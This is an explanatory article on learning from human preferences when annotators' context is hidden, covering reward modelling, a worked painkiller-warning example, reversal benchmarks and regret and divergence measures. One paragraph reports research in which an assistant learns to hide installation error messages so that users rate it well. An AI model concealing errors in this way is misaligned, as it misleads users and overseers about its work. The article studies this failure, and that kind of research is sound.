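# Preference tasks with hidden context: how they are built, how policy divergence is measured, and which failures they reveal

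## What is a contextual preference task?

A contextual preference task is a controlled learning problem in which people want a machine to behave differently on identical inputs. The better behaviour depends on something outside the input, such as who is asking or what that person needs. Researchers call this missing variable the hidden context and write it $z$. They build such tasks because many AI assistants learn part of their behaviour from human judgements, which often depend on facts missing from the training data. The experimenter sets $z$ and knows what each person wanted, so they can train a system in the usual way and check its behaviour against the right answer in every context.

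For example, an assistant answering questions about a common painkiller can give a plain answer (A) or add a warning about drug interactions (B). 70% of its users take no other medication. For them, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, since the warning only gets in the way. The other 30% take other medication, and for them A is worth 0 and B is worth 5. Everyone types the same question, and the assistant does not know which group the user is in.

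| | No medication (70%) | Takes medication (30%) | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain answer | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| B: answer with warning | 0 | 5 | 1.5 |

A and B are a conflict pair: two options whose order of preference reverses between contexts. Most users prefer A, yet B does more good on average, because the people who need the warning need it badly. (The example simply stipulates that one user's 5 and another user's 1 lie on the same scale. With real people that is a substantial assumption.)

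### Learning from comparisons

Developers usually teach an assistant what people want with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect human judgements because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. As Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. An annotator therefore reads a prompt with two candidate answers and marks the better one.

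Such a mark carries limited information. Some interfaces let annotators grade how strongly they prefer an answer; Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale. But developers then reduced the grade to a binary signal for training, as Lambert notes, so models were not trained on the strength of the preference. The preferred answer is also only better than the one it was compared with, and both may be wrong.

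The next step is to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for how much people prefer that answer. Fitting it requires some assumption about how scores turn into choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which gives the probability that a person prefers option $a$ to option $b$ as

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}} = \sigma\big(u(a) - u(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}},$$

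where $u$ is the person's utility. Two equally good options split the choices evenly. A gap of 1 gives the better option 73% of the choices, and a gap of 5 gives it more than 99%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every utility would change nothing.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big),$$

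which is close to zero when the chosen answer already scores well above the rejected one and grows when the order is wrong. If people really do choose by the formula, unlimited comparisons pin down the utilities up to an additive constant.

Finally, developers train the policy, the (possibly random) rule by which the assistant chooses its output. The assistant generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains, the size of the increase depends on both the score and how often the assistant gave that answer before this training.

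All of this assumes one $u$ for everybody. A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), explicitly assumes that comparisons follow the same probability model regardless of who labels them. But real annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's text, lists the ways in which preferences break the axioms that would justify a single score: they drift during labelling, depend on context and framing, and have several dimensions that the reward model reduces to one number.

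### Comparisons with the context missing

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, gave the problem its present form. They define hidden context as any information that affects people's annotations but does not enter the reward model. In the mathematics this is a small change. The utility $u(a)$ becomes $u(a, z)$, and each comparison comes with its own $z$, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}_z$. Since nobody records $z$, the learning algorithm has access only to the average

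$$p(a, b) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}_z}\big[O(a, b, z)\big],$$

where $O(a,b,z)$ is 1 if $u(a,z) > u(b,z)$, 0 if the order is the other way round, and ½ for a tie. Each person here chooses without error, so all the randomness comes from not knowing who is choosing.

For the assistant, let $z = 0$ stand for a user without medication and $z = 1$ for a user with it. Users of the first kind always pick A and users of the second kind always pick B, so

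$$p(A, B) = 0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7.$$

The Bradley–Terry model reproduces a 70% win rate only when A's score exceeds B's by $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. The reward model applies that gap to every user, including those who need the warning.

The comparisons record neither the size of the stakes nor the disagreement between users. If the warning had been worth 500 to the medicated users, they would still have picked B every time, and the data would be the same. A population in which everyone mildly prefers A, by 0.85, and chooses a little erratically would also produce 70%, so anonymous comparisons of this one pair cannot show whether users disagree.

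The result depends somewhat on how people choose. If users chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula instead of always picking the option they prefer, those who barely mind the warning would often pick B, while medicated users would almost never pick A. A's overall share would then fall to about 51%, so it would still win narrowly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot for college applicants. The company asks customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of customers come from high-income families, most feedback favours other content, and training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but seriously harms the students who depend on the money. When there are more than two options, the pooled scores rank them by the Borda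 count, a voting rule that orders options by their average probability of being preferred to the others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics (2026)* concludes more generally that a score pooled from many evaluators depends on how developers sampled the comparisons and which loss they minimised, so it does not represent a neutral "human preference".

We can judge how bad such an outcome is by comparing it with the oracle policy, the best policy for a system that has access to the hidden context. The oracle policy gives A to users without medication and B to users with it, and earns an average of $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 5 = 2.2$ per user.

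A context-blind policy behaves the same way whatever $z$ is. Suppose it adds the warning with probability $q$, for everybody alike. Its average value is

$$0.7\,(1 - q) + 1.5\,q = 0.7 + 0.8\,q,$$

which rises steadily with $q$. Always warning earns 1.5, the most that any context-blind policy can get. Warning 30% of the time, in proportion to the number of users who need it, earns only 0.94. Never warning earns 0.7, the worst value in the whole family, and this is the policy that the pooled reward model favours. (The value that a policy loses relative to the oracle is its regret.)

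"Context-blind" describes a system's behaviour, not its inputs. An assistant that has the user's medication list but ignores it is context-blind. Without the list, an assistant may still avoid being context-blind if it uses a cue, which is an observable feature that carries information about $z$. A passing remark about blood-pressure tablets could be such a cue.

### Where hidden context comes from

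Missing information about the user is only one cause of hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues name four sources. The medication and Pell Grant examples both illustrate the most familiar one, in which annotators want different things. Each annotator may be consistent, but developers pool the answers anonymously, so the annotator's identity becomes $z$.

Hidden context can also arise without disagreement between people, when developers combine data that annotators labelled for different objectives. In Anthropic's 2022 HH-RLHF dataset, annotators chose the more helpful answer in one part of the data and the less harmful answer in another. Given a request for dangerous instructions, the same annotator could reasonably favour a full reply under the first objective and a refusal under the second. A reward model trained on both parts is not given the objective behind each choice, so the objective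 is the hidden context.

Another source of hidden context is partial observability, where the person choosing knows something that the learning system does not. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of preferences that change with the day of the week or the month of the year, in a dataset whose dates the reward model ignores. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice (2026)* describes $z$ as an index of annotator type, rubric or situational factors, which includes many of these cases.

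The remaining source is irrational or noisy judgement. Suppose a person has a stable value $\mu(a)$ for each option but misjudges it slightly on each occasion. Then $u(a, z) = \mu(a) + z(a)$, where each error $z(a)$ is drawn independently from a normal distribution. The Thurstone–Mosteller model, an old model of noisy choice, is therefore a special case of hidden context. Real errors often don't fit this model. Lambert lists biases such as judging an answer by its opening words and favouring long answers and flattery.

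The same averaging formula covers noise and the other sources, but noise should be handled differently. An assistant should adapt to a user's medication but not to an annotator's tiredness. A system that learned to predict each annotator's lapses and cater to them would fit the data better but serve people worse. The statistical review similarly says that the main difficulty is deciding what to estimate, before anyone fits a richer model. In the tasks that follow, $z$ changes which behaviour is better for someone.

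### Who lacks the context

The word "hidden" is ambiguous because at least four parties may lack $z$: the labeller, the reward model, the policy, and the evaluator who later judges whether the policy behaved well. The medication example goes wrong in a different way depending on which one lacks $z$.

So far, the labellers have been users who judged answers to their own questions and knew their own medication. Now suppose a hired annotator judges answers to a stranger's question. An annotator who finds warnings fussy will mark A for medicated and unmedicated users alike. The labels then contain no information about $z$, and adding medication lists to the reward model's input later would not recover it.

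Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study a sharper version in which the policy has information that the human judge lacks. Their assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the user. If the user sees no errors and takes that as a good sign, their feedback rewards the assistant for hiding errors, and it learns to do so. Lang and colleagues describe this setting as the complement of the one in Siththaranjan and colleagues, where the human has relevant information that the learning algorithm lacks.

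When the reward model is the one that lacks $z$, it produces the pooled score from before, with A ahead by 0.85 for everyone. Giving the policy every user's medication list would not fix this. Training would still push the policy towards A for the patients it can now identify, because A scores higher.

The opposite arrangement is much less harmful. Suppose the reward model sees the medication list and has learned the true utilities, while the policy still sees only the question. Over many users, the policy's average reward is 0.7 for A and 1.5 for B, so training leads it to warn everyone. It falls short of the oracle's 2.2 only because it lacks information. Asking the user could close this gap, but further training on the same inputs cannot.

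In some cases, a party has only an estimate of the context. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences (2026)* uses $z$ for a user's true context, which nobody observes, and $z'$ for the estimate that a neural network infers from a set of that user's choices. Both the reward model and the policy receive $z'$, so their performance depends on how much information about $z$ it retains.

The evaluator can also overlook the hidden context. An evaluator who counts only which answer users prefer, without asking who the users are, would report that never warning beats always warning by 70 to 30, and would miss that never warning produces less than half as much value.

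In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters for language models. They took 1,881 underspecified queries, such as whether coffee is good for you, and generated plausible follow-up questions with answers, for instance that the user has hypertension. They then compared pairs of models with no context, with context for the evaluator only, and with context for both the evaluator and the responding model. Context raised agreement between evaluators by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points for language models acting as judges and 3 to 5 for humans. In some cases it reversed which model came out ahead. The models date from 2024, so the rankings are out of date, but separating the settings is still useful. Giving context only to the evaluator shows which users a model's default answer suits, which for an assistant that never warns would be the 70%.

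More recently, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, collected answers to health and finance questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A language model judge, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a specific user whose profile it received. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advising wrote the profiles. Without a profile, the judge rated the answers about 5 ("safe"). With one, its ratings of the same answers dropped to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users but stayed at 5 or 6 for users of low vulnerability. The researchers did not formally validate these ratings against human ones. They advise caution about the size of the drop and put more trust in its direction, which was the same for all three models in both domains.

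## How is a test with a hidden context built?

To turn the medication example into a test, an experimenter must decide who knows the context, what each answer is worth in each context, how often the contexts occur, and where the labels come from. These decisions determine what a score means.

### Setting up the task

The experimenter first chooses $z$ and decides who observes it. Here $z$ again marks whether the user takes other medication. Users label answers to their own questions, so they know $z$. The reward model and the policy receive only the question, while the evaluator has the medication records. If the policy also received those records, the test would measure whether it uses the context rather than how well it answers without it.

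The experimenter next specifies the true rewards for each context, which in this example are the values in the original table. The experimenter has to store them separately from the comparisons because the comparisons do not record the stakes.

One context occurs 70% of the time and the other 30%. So far every question has been a conflict pair, but a realistic test also includes questions on which all users agree, such as whether to keep tablets in a damp bathroom. Suppose only 20% of the comparisons are conflict pairs. A reward model that always picks the answer the majority prefers gets every agreed comparison right and 70% of the conflict pairs, so its accuracy is $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 94\%$, even though it is wrong for every medicated user who asks about the painkiller. *DyCoRM* (2026), which concerns reward models for generated images, therefore favours image pairs whose ranking changes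 with the criterion, and recommends reporting what share of the test they make up.

The experimenter also sets how reliable any cue is. Suppose 80% of medicated users mention their tablets in the question, and 10% of the others mention tablets for an unrelated reason. A mention then raises the probability that a user takes medication from 30% to $0.24/0.31 \approx 77\%$, and its absence lowers the probability to about 9%. The best policy with this cue warns only the users who mention tablets, and earns $0.24 \times 5 + 0.63 \times 1 = 1.83$ on average.

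To generate labels, a program draws a user, records which answer that user prefers and then deletes $z$. Ten thousand draws give about 7,000 labels for A, though such simulated labels may not resemble those of real people. Language models can also write and label the data. In *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026), a model writes questions to which some criterion might apply, other models answer them, and judges score each answer with and without the criterion. The method drops questions for which the criterion makes too little difference, probably including the bathroom question, and ranks the remaining pairs by how well the criterion explains which answer wins.

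Finally, the experimenter computes baselines:

| Policy | Average value | Users who get the answer they prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 2.2 | 100% |
| Warns users who mention tablets | 1.83 | 87% |
| Always warns (best context-blind policy) | 1.5 | 30% |
| Never warns (majority choice) | 0.7 | 70% |

A test needs to state which of the two columns it scores.

Published accuracies are hard to interpret without such baselines. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) compared seven reward models whose scores on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, ranged from 59% to 84%. All seven scored between 60% and 69% on everyday subjective questions when they had no information about what the user wanted. The paper's explanation is that people split roughly 70 to 30 on such questions. If so, the best of these models did about as well as a model that always picks the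 majority's answer.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has a different problem. Its answers either satisfy or violate a particular user's wishes, but a model can do fairly well by picking the answer that is better for anybody. The top accuracy was 75.94%, and the models reached their scores without seeing the user's profile. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal wishes and general quality. Their human ratings support that explanation, since the preferred answers averaged about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones between 4.3 and 4.6.

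### Three test sets

A sample from the training distribution shows how well the system would do if deployment resembled training, but not why it succeeds. For example, a policy that reads a user's medication list and one that reacts to the word "tablets" may both do well on the sample.

The context-swap set keeps the question and the two answers fixed while changing $z$ and whatever the system is told about it. For example, the experimenter replaces a list containing a blood thinner with an empty one and checks whether the system switches from B to A. A system that ignores the list gives the same answer both times, so it is right exactly once on each conflict pair. Its accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing, but it never gets both versions right, whereas random guessing does so a quarter of the time.

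In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show how much results from the two kinds of test can differ. They studied reward models that receive a user's past choices in the prompt. On one dataset, adding these choices raised training accuracy from about 49% to 97% for a Qwen model and to nearly 100% for a Llama model. The researchers then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the history without changing the texts. The history now described a user with the opposite tastes, but on average 86% of the initially correct predictions stayed the same. Wang and colleagues suspect the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions a user had asked before.

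The failure in Wang and colleagues' experiment does not extend to every model that learns from examples in its prompt. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model whose accuracy on reversed labels rose to as much as 89% as the number of examples in its prompt grew. The model followed the examples even when they favoured harmful or dishonest answers, which developers may not want.

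In the remaining test set, the cue no longer predicts the context. Suppose 31% of users still mention tablets, but the rate is now the same in both groups. The policy that warns only those users earns

$$0.3 \times 0.31 \times 5 + 0.7 \times 0.69 \times 1 \approx 0.95,$$

down from 1.83 and well below the 1.5 from warning everyone. A policy that reads the medication list correctly still earns 2.2. If there is no list and the mention was the only information about $z$, no policy can beat 1.5 on this set. A low score then shows how heavily the policy relied on the cue, but it does not show that the policy overlooked something better.

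*DynaCF* (2026) applies a similar check to writing style. It rewrites the preferred answer to neutralise its formatting, length or tone while keeping the content, and checks whether the reward model still prefers it. This covers only part of the problem, because these features of the answer carry no information about the user.

### Choosing a setting

One-step choices with known utilities, like the medication example, allow exact calculation and make it easier to find the cause of a failure. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) simulated choices and response times from known reward functions. It used a drift-diffusion process, in which evidence for one option builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold, so people decide faster when the gap in value is larger. Models trained on the choices alone could not adapt to new reward functions, while models that also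 received response times could. This held for both a simple linear attention model and GPT-2, which suggests that the failure came from missing information in the labels rather than from model size. In the medication example, a medicated user with 5 at stake would choose faster than an unmedicated user with 1 at stake, so response times would reflect a difference in stakes that the choices don't show.

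In a simulated control task, the policy takes many actions, and each one affects what it can do next. In a maze, for instance, $z$ might determine which exit a person wants. The medication example could become a household robot that hands out tablets during the day and can spend a minute checking the medicine cabinet first. The experimenter still knows the true reward and can often find or approximate the oracle policy by planning. But here early mistakes carry forward, the policy can reach situations that no labeller compared, and it can gather information before acting. A poor result may simply come from poor reinforcement learning, so a sensible control is to train a second policy with the same algorithm and give it $z$.

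Language datasets use realistic text and represent different users with attribute scores. HelpSteer2 scores answers for qualities such as verbosity, and *MiCRo* (2025) writes these attributes out as contexts, for example that the answer should be expansive and detailed. The same pair of answers can then have opposite labels for a user who likes detail and a user who likes brevity.

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 18 sets of values from the World Values Survey with 16 combinations of style preferences to make 288 artificial users. The best models picked the right answer about 75% of the time when given a user's full profile, which included some 200 statements about values, and over 99% of the time when given only the relevant statements. The second figure is so high largely because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 had chosen correctly from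 the relevant statements. It confirms that the questions have an answer, and the drop to 75% measures how hard it is to find the relevant facts in a long profile.

Values and style vary independently in this dataset, so the researchers could also test cases where the two conflict, and the models tended to follow the user's preferred style over the user's values. But attribute scores have no common scale of utility. The data do not specify how many points of verbosity are worth one point of accuracy, so an experimenter can count wrong choices but cannot compute regret without assuming an exchange rate.

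### Making preferences reverse

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) make the most direct use of reversals in language data, in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. They start from earlier work on the AlpacaEval and MT-Bench benchmarks, where human annotators agree only about 65% of the time on which of two answers is better. Pitis and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to missing context, such as the user's identity or goals. The figure is compatible with that explanation, since two randomly chosen users in the medication example would agree only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time, although each of them is perfectly consistent. But careless annotators who all want the same thing could produce the same number.

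Their proposal splits the judgement into two steps: choose a context, then judge the answers given that context. If a prompt $x$ leaves several contexts open, the value of an answer $y$ is its expected value over them,

$$u(x, y) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, u\big((x, z), y\big).$$

Now write $p_z$ for $p(z \mid x)$, and let $\Delta_z$ be the difference in value between two answers in context $z$. The average difference is $\Delta = \sum_z p_z \Delta_z$, and hats mark the model's estimates. By adding and subtracting $\sum_z p_z \hat\Delta_z$ and applying the triangle inequality, Pitis and colleagues obtain

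$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \;\le\; \sum_z p_z\,|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z| \;+\; \sum_z |\hat\Delta_z|\,|p_z - \hat p_z|.$$

The first sum on the right is the error in judging answers once the context is known. The second is the error in guessing the context, weighted by the model's estimate of how much is at stake.

In the medication example, A minus B is $\Delta_0 = 1$ and $\Delta_1 = -5$, and the true average is $-0.8$, in favour of the warning. A model that judges perfectly within each context but believes that only 10% of users take medication would estimate the average as $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 5 = 0.4$ and pick the plain answer. The error is 1.2, and all of it comes from misjudging how common each context is ($1 \times 0.2 + 5 \times 0.2 = 1.2$).

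The split helps only if the context is easier to handle than the original preference. With no context, all the difficulty is in judging. At the other extreme, the context could be "the preferred response is B", which makes judging trivial but choosing the context as hard as writing the answer. Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes. Their argument also requires models to change their judgement when the context changes, and they built the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) datasets to measure whether models do so.

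The dataset began with about 42,000 prompts that had no explicitly correct answer. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two reasonable criteria and two good answers, so that each criterion favoured a different answer. It was told to avoid direct opposites such as "short" and "long". For example, one prompt is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion favours nutritional and historical facts, and the other favours the economic impact on the food industry. GPT-4 Turbo then filtered out weak examples and wrote a scenario for each criterion that implied it without stating it, such as a student preparing for a business competition. After more filtering, 10,167 paired examples remained for training and 1,000 for testing. Each pair of answers appears twice, with a different answer preferred each time, so a model without the context can only guess.

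The table gives accuracy on the test set for some of the 2024 models.

| Model | No context | Criterion given | Scenario given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B), base model | 51.8% | 67.9% | 63.4% |
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral reward model after training on RPR | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
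| Human check (100 examples each) | not tested | 97.0% | 95.0% |

All the models gained a lot from context, but the gain was smaller when they had to work out the criterion from a scenario. On Preference Bench, an older dataset that also supplies criteria, GPT-4 Turbo scored 85.4% without the criterion and 86.0% with it, so a high score there is almost no evidence that a model uses context.

The last two rows have caveats. Pitis and colleagues did the human check themselves, with the answers in random order. GPT-4 Turbo generated both the fine-tuned model's training examples and the test, so part of the model's gain may come from learning patterns in GPT-4 Turbo's output. The model also improved on Multifaceted Bench, which other researchers built, but only from 67.9% to 78.7%.

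Pitis and colleagues also tried a criterion that asked for bad answers, under which a model should reverse its usual ranking. On Preference Bench, Llama 3 Instruct (8B) still agreed with the original ranking 86.5% of the time, compared with 30.9% for GPT-4 Turbo. In another experiment, they applied each of five artificial user profiles to the whole RPR test set. On average, the fine-tuned model matched GPT-4 Turbo's labels 80% of the time with the profile and 53% without it. When the profile was instead inferred from 32 choices, the model matched the labels 76% of the time.

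### Reversal datasets since 2024

Several newer datasets also change the criterion but don't require the preference to strictly reverse. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 1,002 rankings of answers under 50 written principles for RABench, the benchmark in *RewardAnything*. They had models write new answers for each principle. Because the answers change along with the principle, a model's score isolates its use of the principle less cleanly than in RPR.

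In *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a single person's preference reverses between contexts. A simulated researcher, for example, wants classical methods in a paper written with one colleague and computational methods in a paper written with another. The new request names the colleague, but the assistant must infer the preference from feedback in eight earlier conversations. A third of the 756 cases contain a conflicting preference from another context, and another third contain a preference that the user has since reversed. None of the ten models tested, all from early 2025 or before, exceeded 50% precision or 65% recall in inferring what the user wanted.

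*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to RPR. Each of its 1,227 pairs keeps the user's remembered preference, the request and four candidate replies the same, and changes only the situation. The preference should guide the reply in one situation but not the other. *PairPref* shows the model the situation, so it is a context-swap test in which the swapped context is not hidden.

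The design improves on RPR in several ways. Lu and colleagues showed another model the request and replies without the preference or the situation, and discarded pairs where it picked the preference-based reply more than once in three tries. A model succeeds on a pair only if it handles both situations correctly. Models also write their own replies, which RPR does not cover because it tests reward models. Two annotators checked 200 pairs and agreed 99.25% of the time on whether the preference applied, but these pairs came from a revised sample, separate from the collection used to evaluate the models. Language models still wrote the data, and one of them judged the generated replies.

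The eight models, all current in 2026, included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. When choosing among the four replies, they got both situations right in 24% to 66% of pairs. The range fell to 4% to 18% when they wrote their own replies, after Lu and colleagues excluded replies that hedged by covering both possibilities. The two tracks have different scoring rules, so these ranges are only roughly comparable. In 71% to 92% of the pairs where they wrote their own replies, the models applied the preference in both situations.

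In one case, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has just enough credit left for coffee from the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the urn coffee when picking from a set of candidate replies. When it wrote its own reply, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop.

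## How is a policy's distance from the intended preferences measured?

In the medication example, always warning scores higher on average, but never warning gives more users the answer they prefer. Which policy is closer to what people wanted depends on whether the measure accounts for the stakes and whether it compares behaviour within each context or only overall.

### Regret

In context $z$, a policy's regret relative to the oracle is

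$$\text{Reg}_z(\pi) = \max_y u(y, z) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid z)}\big[u(y, z)\big],$$

where $\pi(\cdot \mid z)$ describes how the policy behaves towards users in that context. Never warning costs unmedicated users nothing and medicated users 5 each. Weighting by the size of the groups gives an average regret of $0.3 \times 5 = 1.5$, which is also the oracle's 2.2 minus the 0.7 that this policy earns.

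Better training could not remove all of that loss. Without information about the user, no policy earns more than 1.5, so 0.7 of the regret is unavoidable. The other 0.8 is excess regret:

$$\underbrace{2.2 - 0.7}_{\text{regret } 1.5} = \underbrace{2.2 - 1.5}_{\text{unavoidable } 0.7} + \underbrace{1.5 - 0.7}_{\text{excess } 0.8}.$$

How regret divides into unavoidable and excess regret depends on what the policy can observe. Once some users mention their tablets, the best available policy earns 1.83, and unavoidable regret falls to 0.37. A policy that never warns now has an excess regret of 1.13. A policy that always warns had no excess regret before but now has 0.33, although its behaviour is the same.

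This split makes sense only for regret averaged over contexts. In any single context, some policy has zero regret, such as always warning when the user is medicated. The average has an unavoidable part because one policy has to serve both groups.

The worst case is the largest regret in any context, $\max_z \text{Reg}_z(\pi)$. It is 5 for never warning and 1 for always warning. A policy that warns everyone with probability $q$ has a regret of $q$ on unmedicated users and $5(1-q)$ on medicated ones. These are equal at $q = 5/6$, which gives a worst case of about 0.83, the lowest a context-blind policy can reach. The average regret of this policy is also 0.83, slightly more than the 0.7 from always warning, so minimizing the worst case and minimizing the average lead to different policies. An experimenter can compute the worst case without knowing how common each context is, which helps when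 future users are unknown. But a single rare context with large stakes can determine the score.

The average can also be a poor training target when a context is rare. Suppose only one training user in 1,000 takes medication. A policy that never warns then has an average regret of 0.005 but a worst-case regret of 5, and a training run that stops within 0.01 of the best average may settle on it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training that only approximately maximises expected value can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal once the distribution shifts towards situations where that goal and the intended one favour different actions. It also proves that approximately minimising the worst-case expected regret rules out such policies.

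### Comparing choices with the oracle's

Regret requires utilities on a common scale, which many language datasets lack. An experimenter who knows only what the oracle would choose can use the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^*_z \,\|\, \pi_z\big) = \sum_y \pi^*(y \mid z) \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid z)}{\pi(y \mid z)}.$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the oracle policy. The logarithm is natural, so the result is in nats. If the oracle always picks one answer in a context, the formula reduces to $-\ln$ of the probability that the policy gives that answer.

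Now take a policy that ignores the user and gives the plain answer at random 70% of the time. The oracle also gives the plain answer to 70% of users, so the overall frequencies match exactly and the pooled KL is 0. Within the contexts, the policy gives the right answer to unmedicated users with probability 0.7 and to medicated users with probability 0.3. The average KL is

$$0.7 \times (-\ln 0.7) + 0.3 \times (-\ln 0.3) \approx 0.61 \text{ nats}.$$

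| Policy | Average regret | Worst-case regret | Pooled KL | Within-context KL | Within-context total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns users who mention tablets | 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.0002 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Always warns | 0.7 | 1 | infinite | infinite | 0.7 |
| Warns 30% at random | 1.26 | 3.5 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Never warns | 1.5 | 5 | infinite | infinite | 0.3 |

The pooled figure is almost the same for the policy that warns 30% of users at random as for the one that warns mostly the right people. If anything, the random policy looks slightly better.

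The within-context figure fixes this, but it is infinite when a policy never gives the right answer in some context, because the formula then divides by zero. Always warning and never warning both get an infinite score, although one has less than half the regret of the other. An experimenter could replace the zero with a small probability, but the score would then depend mostly on the probability chosen, because $-\ln 0.001$ is 6.9 and $-\ln 0.000001$ is 13.8. Reversing the two distributions makes the problem worse, because the divergence is then infinite whenever the policy gives any answer that the oracle would not.

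Even when the KL is finite, a policy with a higher KL can have lower regret. For a context-blind policy in this example, the average within-context KL equals the pooled KL plus 0.61 nats, so it is lowest for the policy that warns 30% of users at random. Warning 99% of users raises the average within-context KL to 3.2 nats but lowers the regret from 1.26 to 0.71.

Total variation avoids the infinities. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities,

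$$\text{TV}_z = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_y \big|\pi^*(y \mid z) - \pi(y \mid z)\big|,$$

and lies between 0 and 1. If the oracle always picks one answer, total variation is simply the probability of a wrong answer. With two answers, regret in each context is the total variation multiplied by the stake. For the random policy this gives $0.7 \times 0.3 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.7 \times 5 = 1.26$, as in the table. Averaging total variation without the stakes puts never warning ahead of every other context-blind policy, because it is wrong for the fewest people.

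A KL near zero in every context still guarantees low regret if the utilities are bounded. This is because total variation never exceeds $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$ (Pinsker's inequality), and regret in a context never exceeds the total variation times the range of utilities there.

### Accuracy on conflict pairs

Most tests of reward models report accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher score. As the earlier example with 94% accuracy showed, a model can score well overall and still fail on conflict pairs. If 10% of the comparisons are conflict pairs, split evenly between the two orders of preference, a context-blind model that gets every other comparison right scores 95% overall and 50% on the conflict pairs. Another model could also score 95% overall by getting every conflict pair right and 94.4% of the rest, even though it would behave very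 differently towards users with conflicting preferences.

Reporting conflict-pair accuracy separately solves this, but it needs a fairly large test. With only 100 conflict pairs in 1,000 comparisons, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. A context-blind model scores 50% only if the conflict pairs are split evenly between the two contexts. With a 70–30 split it can score 70%, so each context needs its own figure. Accuracy also doesn't account for the stakes of each comparison, however it is reported.

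An evaluator must know the context of each comparison to find the conflict pairs. If no one recorded the context, Siththaranjan and colleagues' $r^2$ statistic estimates from the comparisons how much hidden context matters. If the labelers saw only part of what happened, their mistakes also affect the measured accuracy. Lang and colleagues divide these mistakes into overestimation error and underestimation error.

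### Distances between reward functions

An experimenter can compare the learned reward function with the true one instead of testing a policy. This comparison avoids confusing a bad reward function with bad reinforcement learning. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that a bad reward function can also pass a policy test. If a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the system learns the order A, C, B, it still chooses A. The mistake only shows up when A is unavailable and the system chooses C over B.

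Subtracting one reward function from another doesn't measure how differently they rank policies. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not which policies are better, while two functions with tiny values can be close together and still rank all policies in opposite order, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) observe in *STARC*. In multi-step tasks, another harmless change is potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on future reward and $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Along a path these terms cancel except at the ends, so the best policy stays the same.

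Gleave and colleagues' distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), removes these differences before comparing. It starts by converting each reward function $R$ to a standard form,

$$C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s', A, S') - R(s, A, S') - \gamma R(S, A, S')\big],$$

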